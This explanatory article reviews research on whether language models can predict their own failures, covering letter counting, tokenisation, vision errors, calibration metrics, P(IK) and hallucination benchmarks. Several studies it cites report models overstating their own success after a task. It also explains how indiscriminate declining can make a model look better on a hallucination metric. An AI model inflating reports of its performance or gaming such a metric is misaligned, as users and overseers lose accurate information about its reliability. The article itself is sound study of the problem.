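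The table gives both results as percentages of each model's 500 answers per setting.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled out, reasoning off | Spelled out, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 100 | 5.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 | 96.0 | 0.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 100 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0 | 100 | 67.8 | 99.6 |
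| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With reasoning on, all six models spelled words out most of the time without being asked, which the LessWrong commenter had said models wouldn't do. The two Claude models usually did so in their visible answers even with reasoning off, and they never miscounted.

With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly only 5 times in 100, and it hardly ever spelled a word out. With reasoning on, it was right every time. It had a method that worked, but whether it used that method depended on a setting the researchers controlled. Even with reasoning off, it could have spelled the word out in its answer, as the Claude models did. It may not have recognised the risk of miscounting, or OpenAI may have trained it to be brief in that mode.

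With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 correctly counted the r's in "raspberry" in 95 of 100 attempts, but the w's in "waspbewwy" in none. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure, because the model also correctly counted the five b's in "baspbebbby" in 90 of 100 attempts. It could often count letters in an unfamiliar word without writing them down, but it seems not to have recognised when this would fail. It spelled the word out in only 26 of its 500 answers, so it must have given most of its wrong answers for "waspbewwy" without doing so.

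Halimeh and colleagues tested models only on counting letters, so their results can't distinguish a model that recognises that letters are hidden from it from one that has learned to spell out words whenever it sees a counting question. They note that a model could work on letters internally without writing them, and that the reasoning a company shows may be only a summary of the model's reasoning.

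*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Google, tested 18 newer models, again without tools, on a wider set of tasks that people find easy. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and its strictest score counts a group as solved only if the model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each. One category combines reversing and editing strings with sorting, arithmetic and following strict rules. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% in that category. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% with high reasoning effort but only 55% with low effort, so written reasoning still matters a great deal for tasks of this kind.

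The smallest models sometimes failed after doing the work correctly. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 wrong answers, mostly from small models, in which the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model reached the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer. If Datta and colleagues are right that late layers suppress correct counts, a model can also lose letter information when it answers immediately.

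There doesn't seem to be a comparable 2026 test on unfamiliar words in which models could run code. No published study appears to have asked models to predict their accuracy on letter-level tasks and then compared the predictions with the results. Such a study would show, for example, whether GPT-5.4 predicts lower accuracy on "waspbewwy" than on "raspberry" when it has to answer immediately.

### Zooming in

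Some of the LessWrong commenters proposed a tool that would show a model the letters in a word. Given "strawberry", it would return the ten letters as separate tokens, much as OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, could already crop and enlarge parts of an image. Nearly all tokenizers have a token for every letter, so the tool would be easy to build. One commenter suggested building it into text generation, so that a special token would make the system insert the letters of the next word.

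A critic objected that a model which has always read whole words may not know what to do with letters, just as someone born blind doesn't see normally straight after an operation. Some evidence supports this. When Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to split the word into single letters, the models counted no better. They could read the letters, because they judged whether a film review was positive almost as well when it arrived letter by letter. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness (2026)* offers a possible explanation. It reports that models given single characters rebuild the words internally and use those for later processing, which helps them understand a review but not count letters.

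Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation isn't the reason models miscount, but in this test they didn't ask the models to keep a running count. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, separating the letters helped most when the model also kept a written count. A tool that separates a word's letters would therefore probably work for counting, as long as the model reasoned about what the tool returned.

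The critic also objected that many problems have no obvious place to zoom in. In people's attempts to have Claude play Pokémon, for example, it couldn't tell which trees the player can cut down. No single pixel marks a tree as cuttable, or if one does, the model would need to know where to look. Deciding whether two words rhyme well enough for a poem presents the same problem. A defender of the tool replied that the comparison is limited because spelling doesn't always determine how a word sounds, as with "read" and "bead", and a tool can't reveal information that was never in the text. The critic answered that readers can still infer a good deal about pronunciation from spelling.

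The defender is right that the tool needn't solve every problem to be worth having. But it would only give a model the letters. It wouldn't help the model recognise that a question depends on them, which is the ability the commenters thought was missing.

### Errors that spelling out can't fix

Images seem to present the same difficulty as words, because a model receives an image in small square patches. Long had planned to argue that the patches lose detail, and then did a calculation that pointed the other way. Llama 3.2 Vision appears to use patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each with three colour values of 8 bits:

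14 × 14 × 3 × 8 = 4,704 bits

The model turns each patch into a list of 4,096 values. Even if each value carried only 1.58 bits, enough to distinguish three levels, the list could hold about 6,500 bits. That is enough for every pixel, though the model may not keep them all. Long came to suspect that the cause was training instead, because it mostly rewards recognising what is in a picture and rarely requires the model to identify exactly how two similar trees differ. Training on ordinary text similarly puts little emphasis on spelling.

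Some images can be converted to text, which is the equivalent of spelling out a word. Claude failed a puzzle made of coloured squares when Long gave it screenshots, but solved it when Long typed the grid as text with one token per square. Most images can't be converted so neatly. One question in Humanity's First Exam shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. A model that can read the sign could find each third letter by spelling out the word, but the spelling wouldn't include the letter's colour.

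Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the benchmark's wrong answers to errors of visual perception like this one. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model classified the causes, and a second model's classifications gave a visual share of 72%. These shares describe the benchmark rather than everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were writing the test, and 58% of the final questions include an image.

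More reasoning did little for these questions. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the vision category only from 67 to 70%, while its score on the category that includes string tasks rose from 55 to 97.5%. When a model spells out a word, it retrieves letters it learned in training. It has no such knowledge of a new photograph, so if it misperceives the scene, further reasoning starts from the same mistake.

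Claude models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't check for hedging in correct answers, so the models may have hedged just as often when they were right.

An enlarging tool might prevent some of the visual errors, but this benchmark doesn't show how many, because the models had to work from the original images. Another benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense (2026)*, suggests that part of the difficulty is knowing where to look. It classifies 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at tasks that require intuitive judgements about pictures, and attributes 53% of the failures to perception. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. A model that has overlooked a cue has little reason to enlarge that part of the picture.

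## How is a model's knowledge of its own limits measured?

A model that spells a word out before counting its letters may have expected to miscount, or it may only be following a habit. One way to test whether it recognises the risk is to compare its confidence on each question with whether it then answers correctly. Researchers can measure that confidence in several ways, which don't always agree.

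### Obtaining a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but models use the scale crudely. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on academic subjects, maths and common misconceptions and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those. On scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73, the models still tended to give round numbers. A stated percentage may therefore partly reflect which numbers are common in training text.

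Researchers can also use the probabilities that a model calculates for each token it writes. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer of L tokens:

confidence = (1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Averaging stops answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. This measure doesn't bunch at round numbers, but Cacioli describes it as a measure of fluency. A model could be sure of a fact and still give each token a low probability because there are many ways to phrase the answer. Some companies also don't disclose the probabilities.

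A third method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and see how often it gives the same answer. This measures output consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong, like the Qwen model that kept answering "12" for lists of eleven items.

Probes estimate a model's confidence from its internal values. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs a calculator or a search engine for a question, in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. Each probe gives a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means the model is more likely to need help. They treat this number as the model's internal belief about whether it needs help, though they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. As with letter counts, a probe can find information that the model doesn't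 use.

The last method is to give the model a choice and infer its confidence from what it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write computer programs, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A model with probability p of succeeding can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars, so it should accept only if p is above 0.5. Passing a question on to someone else can serve the same purpose, as in Ackerman's Delegate game. Choices avoid the problem of round numbers, but they also depend on the model's attitude to risk. A cautious model might decline a contract even if it thought it had a 60% chance. A single choice also shows only which side of the threshold the model is on, so distinguishing 60% from 95% takes several contracts with different payoffs.

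### Before or after the attempt

Advance confidence is the probability of success that a model gives before it attempts a task. The model needs this estimate to decide whether to start the task or use a different method. After-the-fact confidence is the probability that the model gives, once it has answered, that its answer is right. It needs this estimate to decide whether to check or withdraw the answer. After-the-fact confidence can draw on more information, because the model can reread its work and may notice a mistake.

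When a model answers immediately, it is easy to measure its confidence before an attempt separately from its confidence afterwards. Barkan and colleagues asked each model for its probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had it attempt the tasks separately. But a reasoning model can write out a complete solution in its hidden reasoning before it gives the forecast, in which case its "advance" confidence is really after-the-fact confidence. Asked whether it could count the r's in "raspberry", for example, the model could spell the word, count three, and report that it was certain to succeed. That forecast might be accurate, but it would take as much work as answering the question.

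Barkan and colleagues dealt with this by setting the reasoning allowance to zero on these short tasks. The results therefore apply to a mode that many people don't use for hard problems. The mode can make a big difference, as it did when GPT-5.4-mini counted the r's in "raspberry", so a forecast that is accurate for one mode could be badly wrong for the other.

Researchers can leave a model's reasoning on when tasks are longer. Barkan and colleagues also gave models software problems that took many steps, such as reading files and running tests, with a limit of 70, and asked for a new forecast after each step. A model is unlikely to solve such a task by reasoning alone before it gives a forecast, because it needs information that it gets only by taking the steps. The later forecasts are partly retrospective, though, because the model has already done some of the work.

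### Ten questions, three models

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 90% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% on the six it gets right and 85% on the four it gets wrong. Model C always gives 60%.

| Model | Average confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 91% | 31 points | 1.0 | 0.29 |
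| C | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of answers right when it states 80% confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the success rate. By this measure, C is perfect and B is slightly worse than A.

Averages can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. B is too cautious by 5 points on its six right answers and too confident by 85 points on its four wrong ones. Many researchers therefore use the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the size of the gap in each group, and average the sizes, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The result is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 85 = 37 points for B, 30 for A and 0 for C.

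Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of the average confidence. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The six successes and four failures here make 24 pairs. B gave the success higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. A and C gave both answers the same confidence in every pair, so their AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. If B had given 85% to one of its right answers, the success would have had higher confidence in 20 pairs and tied in four, for an AUROC of 22/24, or about 0.92.

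AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, researchers choose a cut-off for high confidence and plot the share of right answers that fall above it against the share of wrong answers that do. They repeat this for each cut-off, then measure the area under the resulting curve (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*).

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For A it is

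(6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = 0.33

A model does best on this score by being honest. If its true chance of success is p and it states f, its expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p. For this reason, researchers also use the Brier score as a reward in training.

Since the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, a single score doesn't show which of them is the problem. Fleming and Lau give a formula that separates them:

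Brier score = O + C − R

O depends only on the success rate, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. C is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the success rate at that level. R, the resolution, measures how much the success rate varies between confidence levels. A gets 0.24 + 0.09 − 0, B gets 0.24 + 0.29 − 0.24, and C gets 0.24 + 0 − 0.

C has the best calibration and the best Brier score, but its confidence doesn't help find the four wrong answers. A user can correctly infer from its 60% ratings that about four in ten answers will be wrong, which is useful for deciding whether to rely on the model at all. With B, a user could find every error by checking only the answers rated 85%. If the pattern held on new questions, the user could also correct B's ratings by treating 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". Correcting A in the same way would change its 90% ratings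 to 60%, making them identical to C's. A model's calibration therefore doesn't show how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

None of this can be calculated from one general statement, such as "I'm bad at counting letters". Fleming and Lau make the same point about people who rate their own memory once on a scale of 1 to 10. Someone whose rating is too high may be good at telling which memories are wrong but reluctant to give a low rating, or may be unable to tell. Only ratings of individual answers can distinguish these two cases.

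### Separating self-assessment from ability

One weakness of AUROC is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will get half of them right by luck, and it has no evidence to tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. On an easier task, it has more evidence both for answering and for judging its answers. A stronger model finds the same task easier, so it may have a higher AUROC without being better at using its evidence to assess itself.

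Psychologists address this with signal detection theory, which applies to tasks with two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used one task in which a model had to decide whether a sentence was missing a "the". The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence for a missing word, and that it answers "missing" when the evidence passes a cut-off. The evidence varies, so it forms one bell curve for altered sentences and another for intact ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

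d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences it calls altered. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If a model has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

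An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence, and would be surest when the evidence was furthest from the cut-off. A given d′ therefore implies a certain level of discrimination. The measure meta-d′ reverses this calculation: it is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

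M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as the model losing 30% of the available evidence when it rates its confidence.

Servajean and Servajean measured GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three such tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 sentences for each combination of model and task, and found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. In one comparison, DeepSeek judged whether sentences were positive or negative, and Mistral judged whether sentences came from speech or writing. DeepSeek had the higher AUROC, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. DeepSeek's larger d′ would have raised its AUROC. Because the models did different tasks, the comparison doesn't settle which one assesses itself better.

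The correction is imperfect even for people. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from experiments in which people made visual judgements. The M-ratio removed most of the effect of task difficulty, and no other measure was clearly better overall. But the M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny d′ magnifies small errors. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy, and at least 100 trials per person. Rahnev also warns that an M-ratio below 1 may not mean evidence was lost, since mixing easy and hard questions can change the ratio too.

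The M-ratio has a more basic problem with open-ended questions, because a question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't have two alternatives from which to calculate d′. Some researchers use "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but Cacioli points out that both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio ends up close to 1 whether or not the model assesses itself well. This objection appears to apply to Dai and Wang, who calculate both numbers from how confidence separates right and wrong answers. They found higher M-ratios with a confidence scale of 0 to 20 than with one of 0 to 100, but that may not mean models assess themselves better on the shorter scale.

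Cacioli used M-ratios in an earlier version of the paper, which appears to be the source of the results that Liu and colleagues quote in their survey, and has since replaced them with a measure from information theory:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. In the ten-question example, the result is 1 for Model B and 0 for the other two. The measure works for any kind of question, but it has no ideal observer to show how well a model could have done given its ability. In Cacioli's own tests of four small open models, the measure ranked them in the same order as AUROC.

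### Deciding what a model can do

All these measures also need a correct record of which answers were right. Cacioli first used a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and later had people check 1,200 of its decisions. The program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. In the original results, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. After Cacioli improved the scoring, Mistral's measured accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most. The link between higher accuracy and less informative confidence became weaker on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

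Even with perfect scoring, one attempt is weak evidence about a model's limits, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked each model every question ten times without tools. They counted a question as within the model's ability only if all ten answers were right, and otherwise labelled it as needing a tool. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

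This rule becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. A model that is right with probability p on each run passes N runs with probability p^N. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 95% of the time and the b's in "baspbebbby" 90% of the time. At those rates, its chance of passing on "raspberry" would be 77% with five runs, 60% with ten and 46% with fifteen. For "baspbebbby", it would be 59%, 35% and 21%. If the pass mark were at least six correct runs out of ten, it would pass on each word more than 99% of the time.

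Cheng and colleagues found that adding runs had the same effect. The table gives the percentage of questions labelled as needing a tool, averaged over the four models.

| Questions | 5 runs | 10 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 22.5 | 28.2 | 31.4 |

Increasing the randomness of the models' answers had a smaller effect, raising the arithmetic figure from 29.9 to 33.3% and hardly changing the other.

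A strict pass mark makes sense for deciding whether a model can do without a calculator, since an occasional wrong sum may be unacceptable. But it can make an accurate forecast look overconfident. If GPT-5.4 gave itself a 90% chance on "baspbebbby", that would be exactly right for a single attempt, but it would look 55 points too high against a pass mark that the model meets only 35% of the time. Researchers therefore have to ask the model about the same kind of success that they score. If they ask about one attempt, they can compare the answer with the share of runs that succeeded.

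Scoring only one run per question causes a different problem. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the best forecast would be 50% every time, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Random guessing would get the same score, even though the model's forecasts were accurate, because only luck separated its successes from its failures.

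## Can models predict which questions and tasks they will fail?

Language models have had some ability to predict their own failures since at least 2022. That year, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this ability in four early models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and reported the results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The models continued the text they were given and had not been trained as chat assistants.

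On multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave each lettered option. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration got much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely. Picking the most plausible of several answers was easier than recognising that none of them was right. A model that answers in its own words faces the harder problem, because all the answers it thinks of may be wrong.

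### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues used two measures for answers in the model's own words. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model gives, after an answer has been produced, that the answer is right. The model first answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability the model gave to "(A)" as P(True).

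They tried this on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and Python programming. Without examples to follow, the models gave most answers a P(True) near 50%. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. One possible reason is that a model's own mistakes are, by definition, answers it has already treated as plausible.

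P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a form of advance confidence, judged from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to produce this number, rather than having the models state it in words, and trained the whole model to make it accurate. For each trivia question, they collected 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushed the output towards two thirds.

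A model can have a high success rate without knowing the answer, though. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking a number at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

After training on trivia, the largest model predicted its success on new trivia questions well. The table shows how well it predicted its success on other tasks, with and without additional training on arithmetic, story completion and Python. Neither training set included maths word problems.

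| Task | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The transfer failed most clearly on story completion, where the model's Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. It gave a low P(IK) to nearly every passage, including those it could complete. On arithmetic, it ranked the problems well from the start, but its confidence was at the wrong level until it had trained on arithmetic too. The broader training also improved its ranking of maths word problems, but changed it from mostly underconfident to overconfident on them.

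P(IK) did change sensibly with some kinds of prompt that the training never covered. It rose when the prompt included a document relevant to a trivia question or a correct hint for a maths problem, and it also changed appropriately when hints were misleading. So the model had learned more than a list of easy topics. But a developer who trained the model on trivia couldn't have relied on its confidence elsewhere.

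### Hard and easy questions

People who use a chatbot usually see only the confidence it states in words. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of this stated confidence in 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The newest models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. On most of the tests, each model reasoned in writing, then answered and gave a probability of being right. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by an average of 9 percentage points.

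The results behind that average differed widely between tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right on average. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

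The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that always stated 85% confidence would look underconfident by 10 points on a test where it got 95% right, and overconfident by 25 points on one where it got 60% right. The 9-point figure therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would have been larger on a harder set.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty without changing the type of question. A question might describe a man who has reached 80. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 10%, and 80% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

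The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, against an actual probability of 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The correlation between confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But a model could do well on this test by remembering the life tables and calculating carefully. The uncertainty comes from how long people live rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge, so the result may be weak evidence that reasoning models are better at spotting such gaps.

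The researchers also left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no way to score them. In these few responses, the model may have recognised its limits.

An earlier comparison, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o varied less with difficulty than people's did. The models' confidence also changed when the prompt told them to answer as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race, gender or age, although their accuracy stayed the same. At least part of their stated confidence therefore imitated how confident such a person would sound.

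### Drawings and trivia

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, compared chatbots with people on the same tasks. One experiment used a game like Pictionary, in which players guessed words from sketches that amateur artists had 20 seconds to draw. After five practice drawings with feedback, players forecast how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. The researchers tested 164 people, and ran the whole game 30 times each with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in May and June 2024.

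Early in 2025, they ran a similar experiment with 22 trivia questions. Each asked whether a number, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season, was above or below a given value. The table shows the average number of correct answers in both experiments.

| Test | Player | Forecast | Correct | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
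| Drawings (20) | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Drawings (20) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Trivia (22) | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Trivia (22) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia (22) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Trivia (22) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini forecast that it would recognise ten of the 20 drawings, but it recognised fewer than one in 20 and afterwards estimated its score at 14. It had probably got most of the practice drawings wrong too, and it still forecast ten after receiving feedback on them.

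ChatGPT-4 recognised as many drawings as people did and forecast its score about as well, but afterwards it overestimated its score by 3.6. It could still tell its better guesses from its worse ones, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's AUROC was 0.74, but this is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own summary by Bittel, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task, which is true of the drawings but not of the trivia. After the trivia, both Claude models' estimates were closer to their real scores than their forecasts had been, while people's estimates moved further away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was underconfident throughout, and its AUROC of 0.65 was well above people's 0.50. The questions were so obscure that people were mostly guessing, so they had little to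 base their confidence on.

In another experiment, two chatbots predicted the results of American football games and estimated their own accuracy. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 67% and got 66% right, while Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, estimated 66% and got 57% right. Even in these early chatbots, overconfidence depended heavily on the model and the task.

### When a model can decline to answer

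Outside an experiment, declining is often the useful response to a question a model can't answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models decline such questions with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

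The company publishes what it calls a hallucination rate for each model. These are some of the rates from autumn 2026.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other rates come from Artificial Analysis' October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

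GPT-6.2 Astra didn't give false answers to 59% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so the denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate is better understood as how often a model guesses when it doesn't produce the correct answer. GPT-6.2 Astra actually has the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

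A low rate can come from self-knowledge or from a greater willingness to decline. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, gets 150 wrong and declines 150. Its rate is 150/300, or 50%. If it also declined 350 of the questions it would have got right, it would still give 150 wrong answers, but its rate would drop to 150/650, or 23%. The model would score much better despite being less useful and making just as many mistakes.

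LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. It probably declines most questions, and it's unlikely to understand the limits of its knowledge better than GPT-6.2 Astra does. Reasoning effort also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's listed rate is only 4% at medium effort.

A model can also have a high hallucination rate but give few false answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has the best net score, 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, the model gives false answers to about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 21% that it answers falsely, would then be around 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

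Accuracy therefore has to be read alongside the rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A model that became cautious indiscriminately would normally lose some correct answers, so this is modest evidence of better judgement, although a model that knows more could lose a few and still score higher. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop in the rate from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

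Researchers could test self-knowledge directly by making each model answer the questions it had declined. If a model got nearly all of them wrong, it had mostly declined questions it could not answer.

### Forecasts for programming tasks

Unlike recalling a fact, repairing a program depends on the steps a model takes as well as on what it learned in training. Barkan and colleagues show the contrast between short and long tasks most clearly. They asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They also asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to update their forecasts while working on 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects.

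Every model was overconfident on the short tasks, even though the prompt warned that taking on a problem and failing would be "a very costly mistake". Most could still rank the tasks better than chance. The models were also overconfident on the long tasks, where the prompt told them that the researchers were judging the accuracy of their forecasts and not their success. The table compares more and less capable models on the short tasks and shows how forecasts changed during the long ones.

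| Family | Short tasks, overconfidence | Short tasks, AUROC | Long tasks, overconfidence | Long tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No trend | No trend | – | – |
| OpenAI | No trend | No trend | Fell substantially only for GPT-4o | Rose for all but GPT-5.1 with reasoning |
| Claude | Lower in more capable models | Higher in more capable models, but mostly below several Llama and OpenAI models | Rose for every Sonnet model | For Sonnet models, rose early and then fell below where it began |

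Only four of the ten models' forecasts had a clearly higher AUROC after the task than after the first step. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task.

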